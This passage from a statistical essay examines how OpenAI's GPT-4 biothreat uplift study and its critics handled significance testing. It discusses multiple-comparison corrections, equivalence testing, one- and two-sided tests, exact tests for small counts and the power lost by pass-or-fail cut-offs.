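A correlation of only 0.1 pushes the figure above the conventional 5% threshold. OpenAI's tasks covered different agents and processes, which may have kept the correlation low, but general research skill and familiarity with biology would help with every task.

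The possibility of ties strengthens Marcus's argument. He was counting high scorers, and when high scores are rare, the two groups often have the same number. A tie does not count as a win for GPT-4, so the GPT-4 group has less than a 50% chance of winning each task by luck. If every expert had a 10% chance of reaching 8, for example, the GPT-4 group would win a given task only about 41% of the time, and would win all five, if the tasks were independent, about 1% of the time. The 1 in 32 figure could therefore be too high or too low. A better calculation would repeatedly shuffle the experts between the two groups, as in the Westfall–Young method, and count how often the GPT-4 group wins all five tasks.

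Marcus also quotes an unnamed academic who expected a "massively significant" effect from an analysis of covariance, which compares group averages after adjusting for other differences between people. The academic expected this because nine of the ten accuracy comparisons went in the same direction. But nine small gains can add up to very little, and ten comparisons from two cohorts contain much less independent information than ten separate studies would.

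Marcus writes that with 25 people in each group, a lack of significance shows little, and that a bigger sample would probably have removed any doubt. He is right that it shows little, and OpenAI agreed. But his claim about a bigger sample assumes that the experts' gain was real, which a bigger study would have to test. A larger sample would very likely detect a true gain close to 0.88 points, but it would shrink a gain that came from an uneven draw of volunteers. The expert result also attracted attention because it was the larger of the two results, and picking out the largest result tends to exaggerate an effect.

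Marcus also noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded at formulation, meaning they scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. He took this to mean that experts could be four times as likely to succeed with GPT-4. The same caution applies to this ratio, which is based on only five successes.

Marcus's last statistical point is that researchers can reject a null hypothesis but cannot prove one, so OpenAI had not shown that GPT-4 gives no help with biological weapons. He is right about OpenAI's tests, but an equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is smaller than a chosen limit. OpenAI would need such a test to support its claim of "at most a mild uplift".

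"At most" was a stronger claim than the tests could support. If the footnote refers to the experts, the 90% confidence interval for their gain of 0.88 points has an upper end somewhere between 0.88 and 1.76 points, or at least 0.93 standard deviations. The interval would run from about zero to 1.76 points if the gain were just significant in a one-sided test at 0.05, and a smaller p-value would make it narrower. Whether 1.76 points out of 10 counts as mild depends on how much extra accuracy would be dangerous, and OpenAI said that nobody yet knew.

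Marcus also complained that OpenAI had reported neither a p-value nor the test it used. OpenAI did name its tests in an appendix, a one-sided t-test and the Mann–Whitney test, but it gave no p-value for total accuracy, the result that matters most to his argument.

### OpenAI's own doubts about its tests

Critics had this much evidence partly because OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI published the footnote, even though it makes the results look less reassuring. It also released its data and listed statistical power among the study's limitations, saying that 100 participants allowed it to detect "only very large effect sizes".

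Despite the lack of statistical significance, OpenAI said in its discussion that the research-only GPT-4 "may increase" experts' ability to get information about biological threats, particularly the accuracy and completeness of their answers. That is close to Marcus's reading of the expert results. He and OpenAI differ mainly over whether OpenAI should have called the effect significant and how prominently it should have said so.

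OpenAI raised the problem of false negatives before its critics did. It wrote that many modern statistical methods are designed to minimise false positives and prevent p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. In evaluations of dangerous models, it argued, false negatives are "potentially much more costly" because they make a tripwire less reliable. It called for statistical methods that capture the risks better, and repeated in an appendix that significance tests were designed to limit false positives, not false negatives.

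OpenAI thought that missing a real effect could be worse than a false alarm, yet its main analysis used a correction that makes misses more common. One defence is that an uncorrected analysis would have been hard to interpret. With 50 tests at a 0.05 threshold and no real effects, OpenAI would expect two or three false alarms, and readers could have drawn alarming conclusions from whichever tasks produced them. Correcting every test and then disclosing the simpler result is more honest than reporting only the analysis that gives the preferred answer.

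The defence would be stronger if OpenAI had given the two analyses equal prominence. A company has an interest in finding that its product is safe, and strict corrections make that finding more likely. Walsh warns that people will continue to perceive a conflict of interest when AI companies fund their own studies and others use the results to judge their models. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the correction for this reason, and Marcus did not think it had. But a researcher who wants a null result can pick a stricter test, the reverse of p-hacking, and readers can rule this out only if the researcher committed to the analysis beforehand.

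### How others reported the result

Most early coverage reported the "mild uplift" without the footnote. In Semafor, Anders (2024), *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, wrote that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* gave the gains in accuracy and completeness and said they were not statistically significant. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* went further, saying the study had found GPT-4 "no more risky than online search". That claim mistakes "not significant" for "no effect" and contradicts OpenAI's statement that the model may help experts.

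The Verge did notice the footnote. Its article, *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, observed that the mild result seemed to depend on how OpenAI adjusted the data. It also said that GPT-4 had given "all participants" a significant advantage in total accuracy. The footnote can be read that way, but OpenAI's wording doesn't confirm it.

People who follow AI safety closely responded to the study with a similar mixture of caution and overconfidence. One forum user who summarized it noted that groups of 25 could not pick up small effects, but still concluded that models had no strong effect on people's ability to make biological weapons. The user added a note about Marcus's essay after a reader pointed it out. Another commenter asked whether the tasks measured the right thing, since experts with only the internet did not seem to perform notably better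 than students. If a PhD in biology makes little difference to the scores, then either the tasks depend mostly on general research skill or the scores are too noisy to show expertise, and noisy scores would also hide uplift from GPT-4. OpenAI partially explained the result by saying that its students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than it had expected. It declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts.

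In a March 2024 commentary, Walsh treated the correction as one of several problems. Walsh wrote that even "at most a mild uplift" might be an overstatement, because the study tested access to information and not the ability to create a threat, and noted that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. Walsh also criticized the experiment for covering only one threat scenario, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of five tasks involving different agents.

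Later research often summarizes the study in a single phrase. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists it as finding "no statistically significant uplift", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes "at most a mild, non-significant uplift". Both descriptions are accurate, but they omit that whether the uplift was statistically significant depended on the analysis. A comparison table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, is more precise, describing the uplift as not significant "after correction".

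*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites OpenAI's study when describing significance tests as one of the main ways to estimate how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. OpenAI had warned against relying on significance alone to make that estimate.

Vaccaro and colleagues put the study's uplift ratio at 1.15, meaning that people with GPT-4 scored about 15% higher than people without it, and record the result as not significant. They warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks", and ask researchers to report raw and corrected p-values together with effect sizes and confidence intervals. If OpenAI had reported all of these in its text for total accuracy in each cohort, Marcus could have tested his one obvious hypothesis at 0.05, a more cautious reader could have divided that threshold by ten, and both would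 have known whether the choice of threshold changed the result.

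## When several tests count as one family

An analyst could test total accuracy in OpenAI's study at a threshold of 0.05, 0.005 or 0.001, depending on which other tests count as part of the same family. Correction formulas take the number of tests as given, so the researchers have to decide which tests to include. That set has to match the claim they want to make, because a correction limits the chance of a false positive anywhere in the set.

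*When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing* (Rubin, 2021) distinguishes three ways of basing claims on tests. In individual testing, researchers make a separate claim for each test. For example, a claim that the model helps with formulation rests on the formulation test alone. If the model gives no help with formulation, researchers using a 5% significance threshold will wrongly claim that it does in 5% of studies, however many other tests they run.

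In disjunction testing, researchers make a claim if any of the tests succeeds. Every test is another chance to make the claim by mistake, so each one needs a lower alpha.

In conjunction testing, researchers make a claim only if every test is significant. Each extra test makes the claim harder to establish, so they don't need to lower alpha.

Rubin illustrates the difference with a comic strip in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and find one for green. By Rubin's reasoning, they can claim that green jelly beans cause acne at an alpha of 0.05, because only one test concerns green jelly beans. They need a lower alpha to claim that jelly beans of one or more colours cause acne, because any of the 20 tests could have led them to make that claim.

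### Three claims about uplift

Suppose researchers test five stages of creating a biological threat, as OpenAI did. The alpha for each test depends on the claim they want the results to support.

| Claim | Kind of testing | Alpha for each test |
|---|---|---|
| The model raises overall accuracy | Individual, with one test of the total | 0.05 |
| The model helps at some stage | Disjunction of five tests | 0.01 |
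| The model gives no meaningful help at any stage | Conjunction of five tests, with the null hypotheses reversed | 0.05 |

A claim about overall accuracy needs no correction if the researchers named it in advance, a condition Marcus's argument leaves out. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (Bender and Lange, 2001) recommends considering a single primary outcome first, but notes that this makes every other result exploratory. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) notes that researchers need no earlier data or good reason for their choice of outcome, as long as they declare it beforehand.

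The claim that the model helps with at least one stage does need a correction. This is a problem if the danger lies in one difficult stage, because the correction reduces the power of the test for that stage, from 55% to 29% in the worked example.

Researchers who know which stage is the bottleneck can avoid this loop by naming that stage in advance and testing it at the 0.05 level. If they don't know, they have to search across several stages, which creates more chances of a false positive.

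Researchers also can't avoid the correction by writing up the five tests as separate claims. If a developer will hold a model back whenever any stage shows significant uplift, all five tests determine one decision. With five independent tests at the 0.05 level, that decision has a false-alarm rate of 23%.

### Whether separate claims need a correction

Rubin thinks researchers correct far too often. *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024) describes cases in which researchers lower alpha as if a significant result on any one of several tests would support a joint claim, but then make only individual claims. For example, if two tests give p-values of 0.010 and 0.040, a Bonferroni correction lets researchers reject only the first null hypothesis, although each claim rests on one test and both results would be significant at 0.05.

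Researchers commonly apply corrections even when they interpret each test individually. Rubin cites a review by García-Pérez of 109 articles that used corrections, and all 109 did this. One of the researchers whose work Rubin criticizes said that a peer reviewer had asked for the correction.

In part of this argument, Rubin repeats Perneger's mistake about Bonferroni by saying that a corrected set of tests supports only the joint claim that at least one effect is real. The statistician Jelle Goeman (2022) objected to this in a review of Rubin's earlier article. If none of the 20 colours causes acne, uncorrected independent tests produce at least one false claim 64% of the time. If two colours do cause it, the figure is still 60%. That rate matters to anyone who wants a paper free of false claims, even if they have no interest in the joint hypothesis.

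Goeman also found that, under Rubin's rule, researchers may claim that teal jelly beans cause acne but may not conclude that at least one colour does, although the second claim follows from the first.

The oddity arises only if the researchers used the p-values to choose their claim, and would have been just as ready to write about mauve if mauve had been significant. If they had singled out teal before they saw the data, they would have made a claim only if teal was significant, and both statements would carry a 5% risk.

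In *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers should correct if, and only if, they emphasize some results more than others because their p-values are small. The correction should then cover every test they could have emphasized for that reason.

They argue that people can game the rules of Rubin and of Bender and Lange. Suppose a company tests three doses of a drug and finds a significant effect only at the highest. It could say that it needed no correction because it had tested three individual hypotheses and made three individual decisions, to market the highest dose and not the other two. Under the emphasis rule, it must correct because it picked the dose by its p-value.

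Researchers can instead report all three p-values with equal emphasis and recommend nothing. They then don't need the correction, but they also can't reject any of the null hypotheses. An uplift study reported this way could inform a later study but could not by itself justify holding a model back.

Hoffmann and colleagues admit that "emphasis" is open to interpretation. They also say that their rule doesn't help when researchers hope to confirm the null hypothesis, as researchers often do when they test the safety outcomes of a new treatment. For that case, Hoffmann and colleagues point towards equivalence testing. A developer hoping to find no significant uplift is in the same position as those researchers.

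### Claiming that the model helps at no stage

When the null hypothesis is no uplift, as is usual, five non-significant results do not show that the model is safe, and a correction makes such results more likely even when the model does provide uplift. Suppose the model raises performance by half a standard deviation at one stage and has no effect at the other four. With 25 people per group and independent tests, the chance that all five results are non-significant is 37% without a correction and 68% with Bonferroni.

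Equivalence testing avoids this by reversing the null hypothesis. For each stage, researchers start by assuming that the model gives meaningful uplift, here at least 0.5 standard deviations, and declare the model safe only if they reject that assumption for all five stages.

Each of these tests can run at the full 0.05. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the safety claim is false. The model then gives meaningful uplift at one stage or more. Pick one of them, say formulation.
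2. To make the false claim, researchers must reject the null hypothesis at every stage, including formulation.
3. The formulation test runs at 0.05, so it wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time.
4. Five rejections together can't be more likely than a rejection at formulation alone. The chance of a false safety claim is therefore at most 5%.

The intersection-union principle applies when a claim is accepted only if every test is passed. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, worked it out for buyers checking the quality of goods. An upholstery fabric, for example, must meet standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. A buyer who accepts a fabric only if it passes every test at level alpha has at most an alpha chance of accepting one that falls short of a standard, however the tests are correlated. Berger contrasts this with Bonferroni,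 which requires each test to be stricter than the overall level.

Berger's analysis of the worst case shows that alpha can't be relaxed, even though five wrong rejections at once would be very rare. The risk of error is greatest when one quality only just fails its standard and all the others are excellent. In an uplift study, this happens when a model has an uplift of exactly 0.5 at formulation and effects far below 0.5 elsewhere. The other four tests then pass almost every time, so only the formulation test protects against the error.

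The method makes it hard for the developer to establish safety. The table shows the chance of doing so when the model truly gives no uplift at any stage, assuming independent tests and the normal approximation from the worked example.

| Stages to clear | 25 per group | 50 per group | 100 per group | People per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 80% | 97% | 50 |
| 2 | 30% | 65% | 94% | 68 |
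| 5 | 5% | 34% | 86% | 91 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% | 74% | 108 |

With groups the size of OpenAI's, a completely harmless model would clear all five stages only 5% of the time. Correlation between the tests raises that chance, because a lucky draw of volunteers helps at every stage. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about 21%.

Testing more stages now makes the safety claim harder to establish, instead of making uplift harder to detect. This gives the developer a reason to leave stages out, so it would be better for someone else to decide, before the study begins, which stages to test and how small an uplift still counts as meaningful.

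Only the all-or-nothing claim is exempt from correction. If the developer instead cleared stages one at a time and removed safeguards wherever a test succeeded, it would be doing disjunction testing and would need a lower alpha. If the true uplift were exactly 0.5 at all five stages, independent, uncorrected tests would wrongly clear at least one stage 23% of the time.

### The wider dispute over correcting

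Epidemiologists have argued against routine correction for decades. The best-known case is Rothman (1990), *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, which objects that reducing false alarms means missing more real effects. Rothman thinks that routine correction depends on a "universal null hypothesis", the idea that chance is the first explanation to consider for whatever researchers observe. He argues that science instead assumes nature follows regular laws, so researchers should follow up surprising findings and accept that some will turn out to be wrong.

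The point about chance is weak for uplift studies, because random assignment inevitably produces chance differences whose size can be calculated. It is also quite possible that a particular model gives no uplift on anything.

Rothman's argument about following up leads is better. Researchers who follow up a false lead waste the effort of another study, but ignoring a true lead may mean losing it. This is a reason to leave tests uncorrected when another study will come before any decision. The argument is less persuasive when a developer will act on the first result.

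Bender and Lange consider correction mandatory when a confirmatory study, which tests a key hypothesis set in advance, bases its final decision on several tests. In exploratory studies, which have an objective but no such hypothesis, they prefer to leave results uncorrected and label them as exploratory.

OpenAI's study fits neither description well. It is exploratory because it named no key hypothesis, but OpenAI wanted a tripwire, which is used to make decisions. Bender and Lange would allow exploratory tests to describe the data but not to decide anything, so by their reasoning a developer who wants to base a release decision on an uplift study has to name the hypothesis first.

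In one of their examples, they call for more correction than necessary. They describe a trial that compares three new treatments with a standard one, and say that concluding all three differ from the standard requires control of the family-wise error rate. But that claim is a conjunction, so if it is the only claim the trial could lead to, Berger's proof shows that the researchers can run each test at full alpha. They need a correction only if they would also have announced that just one or two of the treatments differed.

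In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, Greenland and Hofman (2019) call it unwise to advise against ever correcting when a study has several related outcomes. They also call it absurd to correct for every conceivable comparison. In their view, no statistical formula can determine which tests belong together, because that depends on the purpose of the analysis.

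Their strongest criticism is of Bonferroni, which they think makes sense only if everyone with a stake in the result agrees that real effects are so unlikely, and false alarms so much worse than misses, that a few percent power for each hypothesis is acceptable. The worked example with 50 tests has 9% power, which is close to that level. A developer might accept this tradeoff, but people exposed to the risk seem to have little reason to.

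Greenland (2021), in *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, adds that the right correction depends very heavily on how serious people consider each kind of error, so people with different stakes will inevitably disagree. Greenland suggests that researchers state their funding, goals and planned analysis in advance. Greenland's argument explains the dispute well, but an analyst with five p-values still has to choose what number to divide the significance threshold by.

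The emphasis rule is more practical for that. Hoffmann and colleagues describe an animal experiment with two treatments, two outcomes, four time points, three doses and two groups of mice, which makes 96 tests. One treatment is included only as a check because researchers already know it works, and no one would believe an effect that appeared only at low doses or only in the sickest mice. Only the tests of the two outcomes at the four time points could give a headline result, so the family has eight tests and alpha is 0.05 ÷ 8 instead of 0.05 ÷ 96.

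An uplift study could shrink its family of tests in the same way. If researchers would never have presented participants' ratings of task difficulty as a main finding, tests of those ratings do not belong in the same family as tests of accuracy.

### Hard cases

**Outcomes chosen after seeing the data.** Pawitan and Sjölander describe a trial that compared a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for an index of how well patients function. Multiplying it by ten to correct for the ten tests gives 0.07, which is no longer significant. If the researchers had declared the index their main interest beforehand, the p-value would have needed no correction.

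Suppose another group, which studies only that index, asks for the data on it, runs one test and reports a significant effect. The two groups then reach different conclusions from the same data. If the first group had contacted the second instead, the correction would seem necessary again, because the first group could have chosen whichever specialists studied the index with the smallest p-value.

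Rubin's categories cover this case. If a researcher would have reported whichever of ten outcomes came out best, the claim is a disjunction. But readers can apply the categories only if they know what the researcher would have done with other data, and they can't learn that from the published result.

Even a strict correction, such as dividing the significance threshold by ten, is not enough if the researchers also chose the scoring rule or the cut-off after looking at the results, because nobody can count the tests they might have run. Bender and Lange conclude that such tests, even when corrected, can only describe the data.

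A researcher's intentions matter even with one test. In another of Pawitan and Sjölander's examples, a researcher tests 100 people and gets a result 2.1 standard errors from zero, which is significant at 0.05 in a two-sided test. But the researcher had planned to recruit 100 more people if the result was not significant. Allowing for that possible second test raises the threshold to 2.18, so the same result is no longer significant. Preregistration would at least record the plan.

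If ten independent laboratories each run one test at an alpha of 0.05 on a model that gives no uplift, the chance that at least one reports a false alarm is 40%, the same as for one laboratory running ten independent tests. Yet no one asks the ten laboratories to divide their alpha by ten. Critics of correction say this proves that families are arbitrary, and a researcher could avoid correction by splitting one study into ten papers.

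If the laboratories all asked the same question about the same model, a reader should combine their results instead of correcting for multiple tests, because each result is evidence about the same hypothesis. Suppose each laboratory has 25 people per group and observes an uplift of 0.4 standard deviations, for a p-value of 0.08. With alpha at 0.005, all ten would report no significant uplift. In the pooled data, the uplift is 4.5 standard errors above zero, and the p-value is about 4 in a million.

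Pooling works only if all the results are available. Pawitan and Sjölander imagine 100 research groups testing for effects that do not exist or are too small to detect. About five get significant results by chance, and those five are the most likely to be published. In uplift research, journals may prefer alarming results and developers may prefer reassuring ones, so the selection could run in either direction.

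Suppose a laboratory tests 20 models over several years, each with a single test at an alpha of 0.05. If none of the models gives uplift, the laboratory has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Correcting over all 20 tests would lower alpha to 0.0025, and with 25 people per group, the power to detect an effect size of 0.5 would fall to 15%. The twentieth model would then get a much weaker check because the laboratory had already tested 19 others.

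Rubin's distinction gives a sensible answer because each test supports a decision about one model, and the laboratory's findings about an older model don't affect whether a false alarm about the new one is tolerable. Misses also add up across models. If five of the 20 models gave an uplift of 0.5, the laboratory would expect to miss about two of them at a threshold of 0.05 and about four at 0.0025.

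If the null hypothesis is reversed, so that each model is presumed dangerous, correcting across models favours caution. A regulator might want at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing even one dangerous model in 20 releases. Each safety test would then need an alpha of 0.0025. To have an 80% chance of clearing a harmless model on a single outcome, a study would need about 107 people per group, instead of 50 at an alpha of 0.05.

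The case for correcting is even stronger when the 20 "models" are versions of one product. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive in four independent tests at the 0.05 level. If four versions each barely qualify as dangerous, and a developer runs a separate safety trial on each and releases whichever one passes, the chance of releasing a dangerous product is also 19%.

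## Two-sided tests, exact tests and cut-off scores

A study with a single outcome needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but the choice of test can still greatly reduce its power. A two-sided test sets a higher threshold than a one-sided test, an exact test can be much stricter than its stated alpha, and a pass mark discards most of the detail in people's scores.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

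In the worked example, switching from a one-sided to a two-sided test at 0.05 raises the threshold from 1.645 to 1.96 standard errors, because the two-sided test allows a false-positive rate of only 2.5% in each direction. Power falls from 55% to about 42%. Reaching 80% power would take 63 people per group, compared with 50 for the one-sided test. If researchers also apply a Bonferroni correction for five tests, power is 21% with two-sided tests and 29% with one-sided tests.

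Most researchers use two-sided tests by habit. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* cites reviews in which over 90% of stated hypotheses predicted a direction, yet *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* found an explicit one-sided test in only 4% of psychology articles. *Statistical fallacies in orthopedic research* notes that most statistical software gives two-sided p-values by default. It also says that a conservative test "does not do much harm", although it can miss real differences. In an uplift study, missing a real difference may be the most harmful mistake.

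A good argument for two-sided tests is that AI can make people worse at a task. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that in its early 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a result the programmer Simon Willison describes as surprising. If METR had tested only for a speed-up, it would have found no significant effect and could have overlooked a real slowdown.

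In METR's later data, developers from the original study were instead an estimated 18% faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR considers these estimates unreliable, partly because many developers now refuse to work without AI or hold back the tasks where it would help most. Productivity studies should be able to detect an effect in either direction.

Two-sided tests also protect against researchers who pick the direction after seeing the data. If they see which group did better and then run a one-sided test in that direction, they will find a false effect 10% of the time instead of 5%. *The Search for Significance* points out that readers can't verify when a researcher chose the direction, and that some researchers may use a one-sided test because only that test gives a significant result. For example, a researcher could plan a two-sided test, get a p-value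 of 0.08 and halve it to 0.04. Halving p-values this way doubles the rate of false alarms about uplift from 2.5% to 5%.

A developer that hopes to find no uplift has the opposite incentive, and could turn a one-sided p-value of 0.04 into 0.08 by switching to a two-sided test. Specifying the direction of the test in advance prevents both tricks.

The argument for one-sided tests depends on what people will do with the result. *A randomized, controlled, prospective trial to evaluate the haemostatic effect of Lyostypt*, which compares two products for stopping bleeding during artery surgery, relies on the statistician Bland's rule that researchers may use a one-sided test only if they would respond to a large effect in the other direction as they would to no effect. Surgeons would keep using the standard product whether the new one was worse or equally effective.

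Uplift studies usually meet this condition. If a model makes would-be attackers less competent, a developer has no more reason to withhold it than if it has no effect on them. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* gives a similar example from drug research. A one-sided test suits the question of whether a drug causes more side effects than a placebo, because it is not worth testing whether the drug causes fewer.

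In *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?*, Parmar, Sydes and Morris (2016) argue that researchers who run a two-sided test at 5% to show that a treatment is better are in effect running a one-sided test at 2.5%. In their redesign of a bone cancer trial, switching to a one-sided test at 5% cut the number of patients required from 820 to 646.

Their argument also applies to the disagreement about uplift. If a safety decision depends only on whether the model helps, a two-sided test's only advantage over a one-sided test is a lower false-alarm rate. Researchers who want a rate of 2.5% instead of 5% can set the one-sided test at that rate and justify the extra misses. Those who keep the one-sided test at 0.05 can still report a 90% confidence interval, which would show a large harmful effect on performance.

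A two-sided test is better when a loss of performance would change a decision. For example, a developer comparing two versions of a model would want to know which gives more uplift.

### Exact tests for small counts

Some uplift studies count how many people succeed. In OpenAI's study, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored 8 or more on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it. The usual test for two proportions is the pooled z-test, which divides the difference between them by its standard error:

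1. The pass rates are 16% and 4%, a difference of 0.12. Pooling the groups gives 5 passes out of 50, or 10%.
2. If both groups had a 10% pass rate, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.1 × 0.9 × 2/25), or 0.085.
3. The difference is 0.12 ÷ 0.085 = 1.41 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.08.

This calculation assumes the difference follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation here. A common rule of thumb is to use the approximation only when each group has at least five expected passes, and under the null hypothesis each has only 2.5.

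**Fisher's exact test** avoids the approximation. It holds the total fixed at five passes and calculates how likely each split between the groups would be if GPT-4 made no difference. In that case, the five passes would be distributed at random among the 50 people, 25 of whom have GPT-4.

| Passes with GPT-4 | Passes without | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 32.6% |
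| 2 | 3 | 32.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 14.9% |
| 0 | 5 | 2.5% |

The one-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as favourable to GPT-4 as the one observed, which is 14.9% + 2.5%, or about 0.17. That is more than twice the value from the z-test.

The table also shows why Fisher's test is so strict. With five passes in total, only six splits are possible, so the p-value jumps from 0.025 for a 5–0 split to 0.17 for 4–1. With alpha at 0.05, only 5–0 is significant, so the real false-alarm rate is 2.5%. With four passes in total, even a 4–0 split has a p-value of 0.055, so no result could be significant.

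Researchers set the size of each group but not the total number of passes. Fisher's test treats both as fixed, and has to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every possible total. If every expert had a 10% chance of passing, with or without GPT-4, there would be a 43% chance of four or fewer passes in total, and with so few passes no split between the groups could be significant. Averaged over all the totals, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.4%. "Exact" means only that the rate will not exceed alpha, and it can be far lower.

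**Barnard's test** recovers much of the lost power by letting the total vary.

1. List every possible result, from 0 to 25 passes in each group. There are 26 × 26, or 676.
2. Rank them by how strongly they favour the model, for example by their pooled z.
3. Assume that both groups have the same pass rate, and add up the probabilities of all the results that rank at least as high as the one observed.
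4. Repeat this for every possible shared pass rate. The highest total is the p-value.

For four passes against one, the total is highest, at about 0.12, when the shared pass rate is about 7%. The ranking uses the same z as the approximate test, so the gap between 0.12 and 0.08 comes entirely from the approximation.

**Boschloo's test** follows the same steps but ranks the results by their p-values in Fisher's test. It is uniformly more powerful than Fisher's test and still guarantees the false-alarm rate, as Fay and Hunsberger (2019) explain in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*.

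The **mid-p value** is a simpler adjustment to Fisher's test. It counts only half the probability of the observed result, so the p-value here is 2.5% + 14.9%/2, or about 10%. This adjustment no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but the rate usually stays within that limit. Fay and Hunsberger cite calculations for 3,125 combinations of sample size and pass rate, in which the mid-p false-alarm rate was typically at or below 5% in 90% to 95% of cases.

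The next table compares one-sided tests at the 0.05 level with 25 people per group. The false-alarm column is calculated for a 10% chance of passing for everyone, and the power column for true pass rates of 16% and 4%, the rates observed on the formulation task.

| Test | P-value for 4 against 1 | Smallest significant result against zero passes | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.17 | 5–0 | 1.4% | 22% |
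| Boschloo | 0.11 | 4–0 | 2.6% | 30% |
| Mid-p | 0.10 | 4–0 | 2.6% | 30% |
| Barnard, ranked by pooled z | 0.12 | 3–0 | 4.3% | 38% |
| Pooled z, approximate | 0.08 | 3–0 | 5.6% | 44% |

The formulation result is not significant under any of these tests. OpenAI used Barnard's test, which is not the strictest option for its pass counts. OpenAI does not say whether the test was one-sided. A two-sided version, ranked in the same way, would give a p-value of about 0.23.

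The choice of test matters more when a study's result is clearer. If three people pass with the model and nobody passes without it, Barnard's test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is significant, while Fisher's gives 0.12. Both tests are valid, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the counts could decide whether to report significant uplift.

Fisher's test still has defenders. Fay and Hunsberger describe an argument by the statistician Yates that the total number of passes gives almost no information about which group did better, so the analysis should treat it as fixed. Most commenters on Yates's paper agreed, including Barnard, who had first suggested the alternative. Yates also thought that the complaint about the test's power came from relying too much on fixed significance levels, and that researchers should report the p-value instead of declaring a result significant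 or not.

That is good advice for a scientific paper whose readers can weigh a p-value of 0.055 for themselves, but it is less helpful for a tripwire, which has to either trigger a response or not. If a developer will treat 0.05 as the line, a test with a real false-alarm rate of 1.4% loses power by being stricter than the developer requires.

An exact test is justified when successes are rare, which is why Hong and colleagues replaced their planned z-test with Fisher's test. But Barnard's and Boschloo's tests are also exact, so the same reason supports them equally. Fay and Hunsberger recommend Fisher's test when calculations have to be fast, and tests of Barnard's type when power matters more. Calculation speed is rarely a problem with a few dozen participants.

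### Scores reduced to pass or fail

OpenAI graded accuracy from 1 to 10, but its exact tests used only whether each person scored at least 8. A rise from 3 to 7 therefore has no effect on the result, and a rise from 7 to 8 has the same effect as a rise from 1 to 10. Parmar and colleagues say that splitting a continuous or ordered outcome into two categories always requires a larger sample.

The loss is easy to calculate if scores follow a bell curve and the model raises everyone's score by a small amount d, measured in standard deviations.

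1. The share of people who pass rises by about d × h, where h is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off.
2. If a share p of people pass, the variance of one person's pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). The variance of one person's full score is 1.
3. The information in each measure is the square of the change divided by the variance. This is d²h² ÷ p(1 − p) for passes and d² for full scores.
4. The efficiency of the cut-off is the ratio of the two, or h² ÷ p(1 − p).

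If half the people pass, the curve's height is 0.399 and the efficiency is 0.399² ÷ 0.25, or 64%. If a tenth pass, the height is 0.175 and the efficiency is 34%.

| Share who pass | Efficiency | 25 people are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 16 |
| 20% | 49% | 12 |
| 10% | 34% | 9 |
| 5% | 22% | 6 |

The figure for a median split agrees with the estimate in *Methodological Considerations in the Recruitment and Analysis of Schizotypy Samples* that dichotomising is like losing a third of the data. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) found the same pattern in models for mapping disease, with the largest losses when prevalence was close to 0% or 100%. Pass rates in tests of dangerous capabilities tend to be close to 0%, because researchers set difficult tasks and high pass marks.

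These losses add to those from two-sided and exact tests. In the worked example, suppose a tenth of the control group would pass. An uplift of half a standard deviation raises the pass rate to about 22%. The same 50 people could then produce very different chances of detecting the same effect, without any correction for multiple tests:

| Analysis at alpha 0.05 | Power |
|---|---|
| Average scores, one-sided | 55% |
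| Average scores, two-sided | 42% |
| Passes, one-sided Barnard | 26% |
| Passes, one-sided Fisher | 20% |
| Passes, two-sided Fisher | 11% |

The best argument for a cut-off is that only near-complete success may be dangerous. A person who improves from 2 to 4 out of 10 still can't make a weapon, and many such improvements could raise the average without making anyone capable of an attack. OpenAI says that in principle only a 10 indicates successful execution of a step, but that scores approaching 10 are also worrying.

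A cut-off can even increase power if the model greatly improves a few people's scores and does nothing for the rest. Suppose control scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and the model raises a random 15% of its users to a score of 9. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test of the averages has about 31% power. Barnard's test on the number of people scoring 8 or more has about 55%, because such scores are very rare without the model. Fisher's test on the same counts has only about 32%, almost no better than the test of averages.

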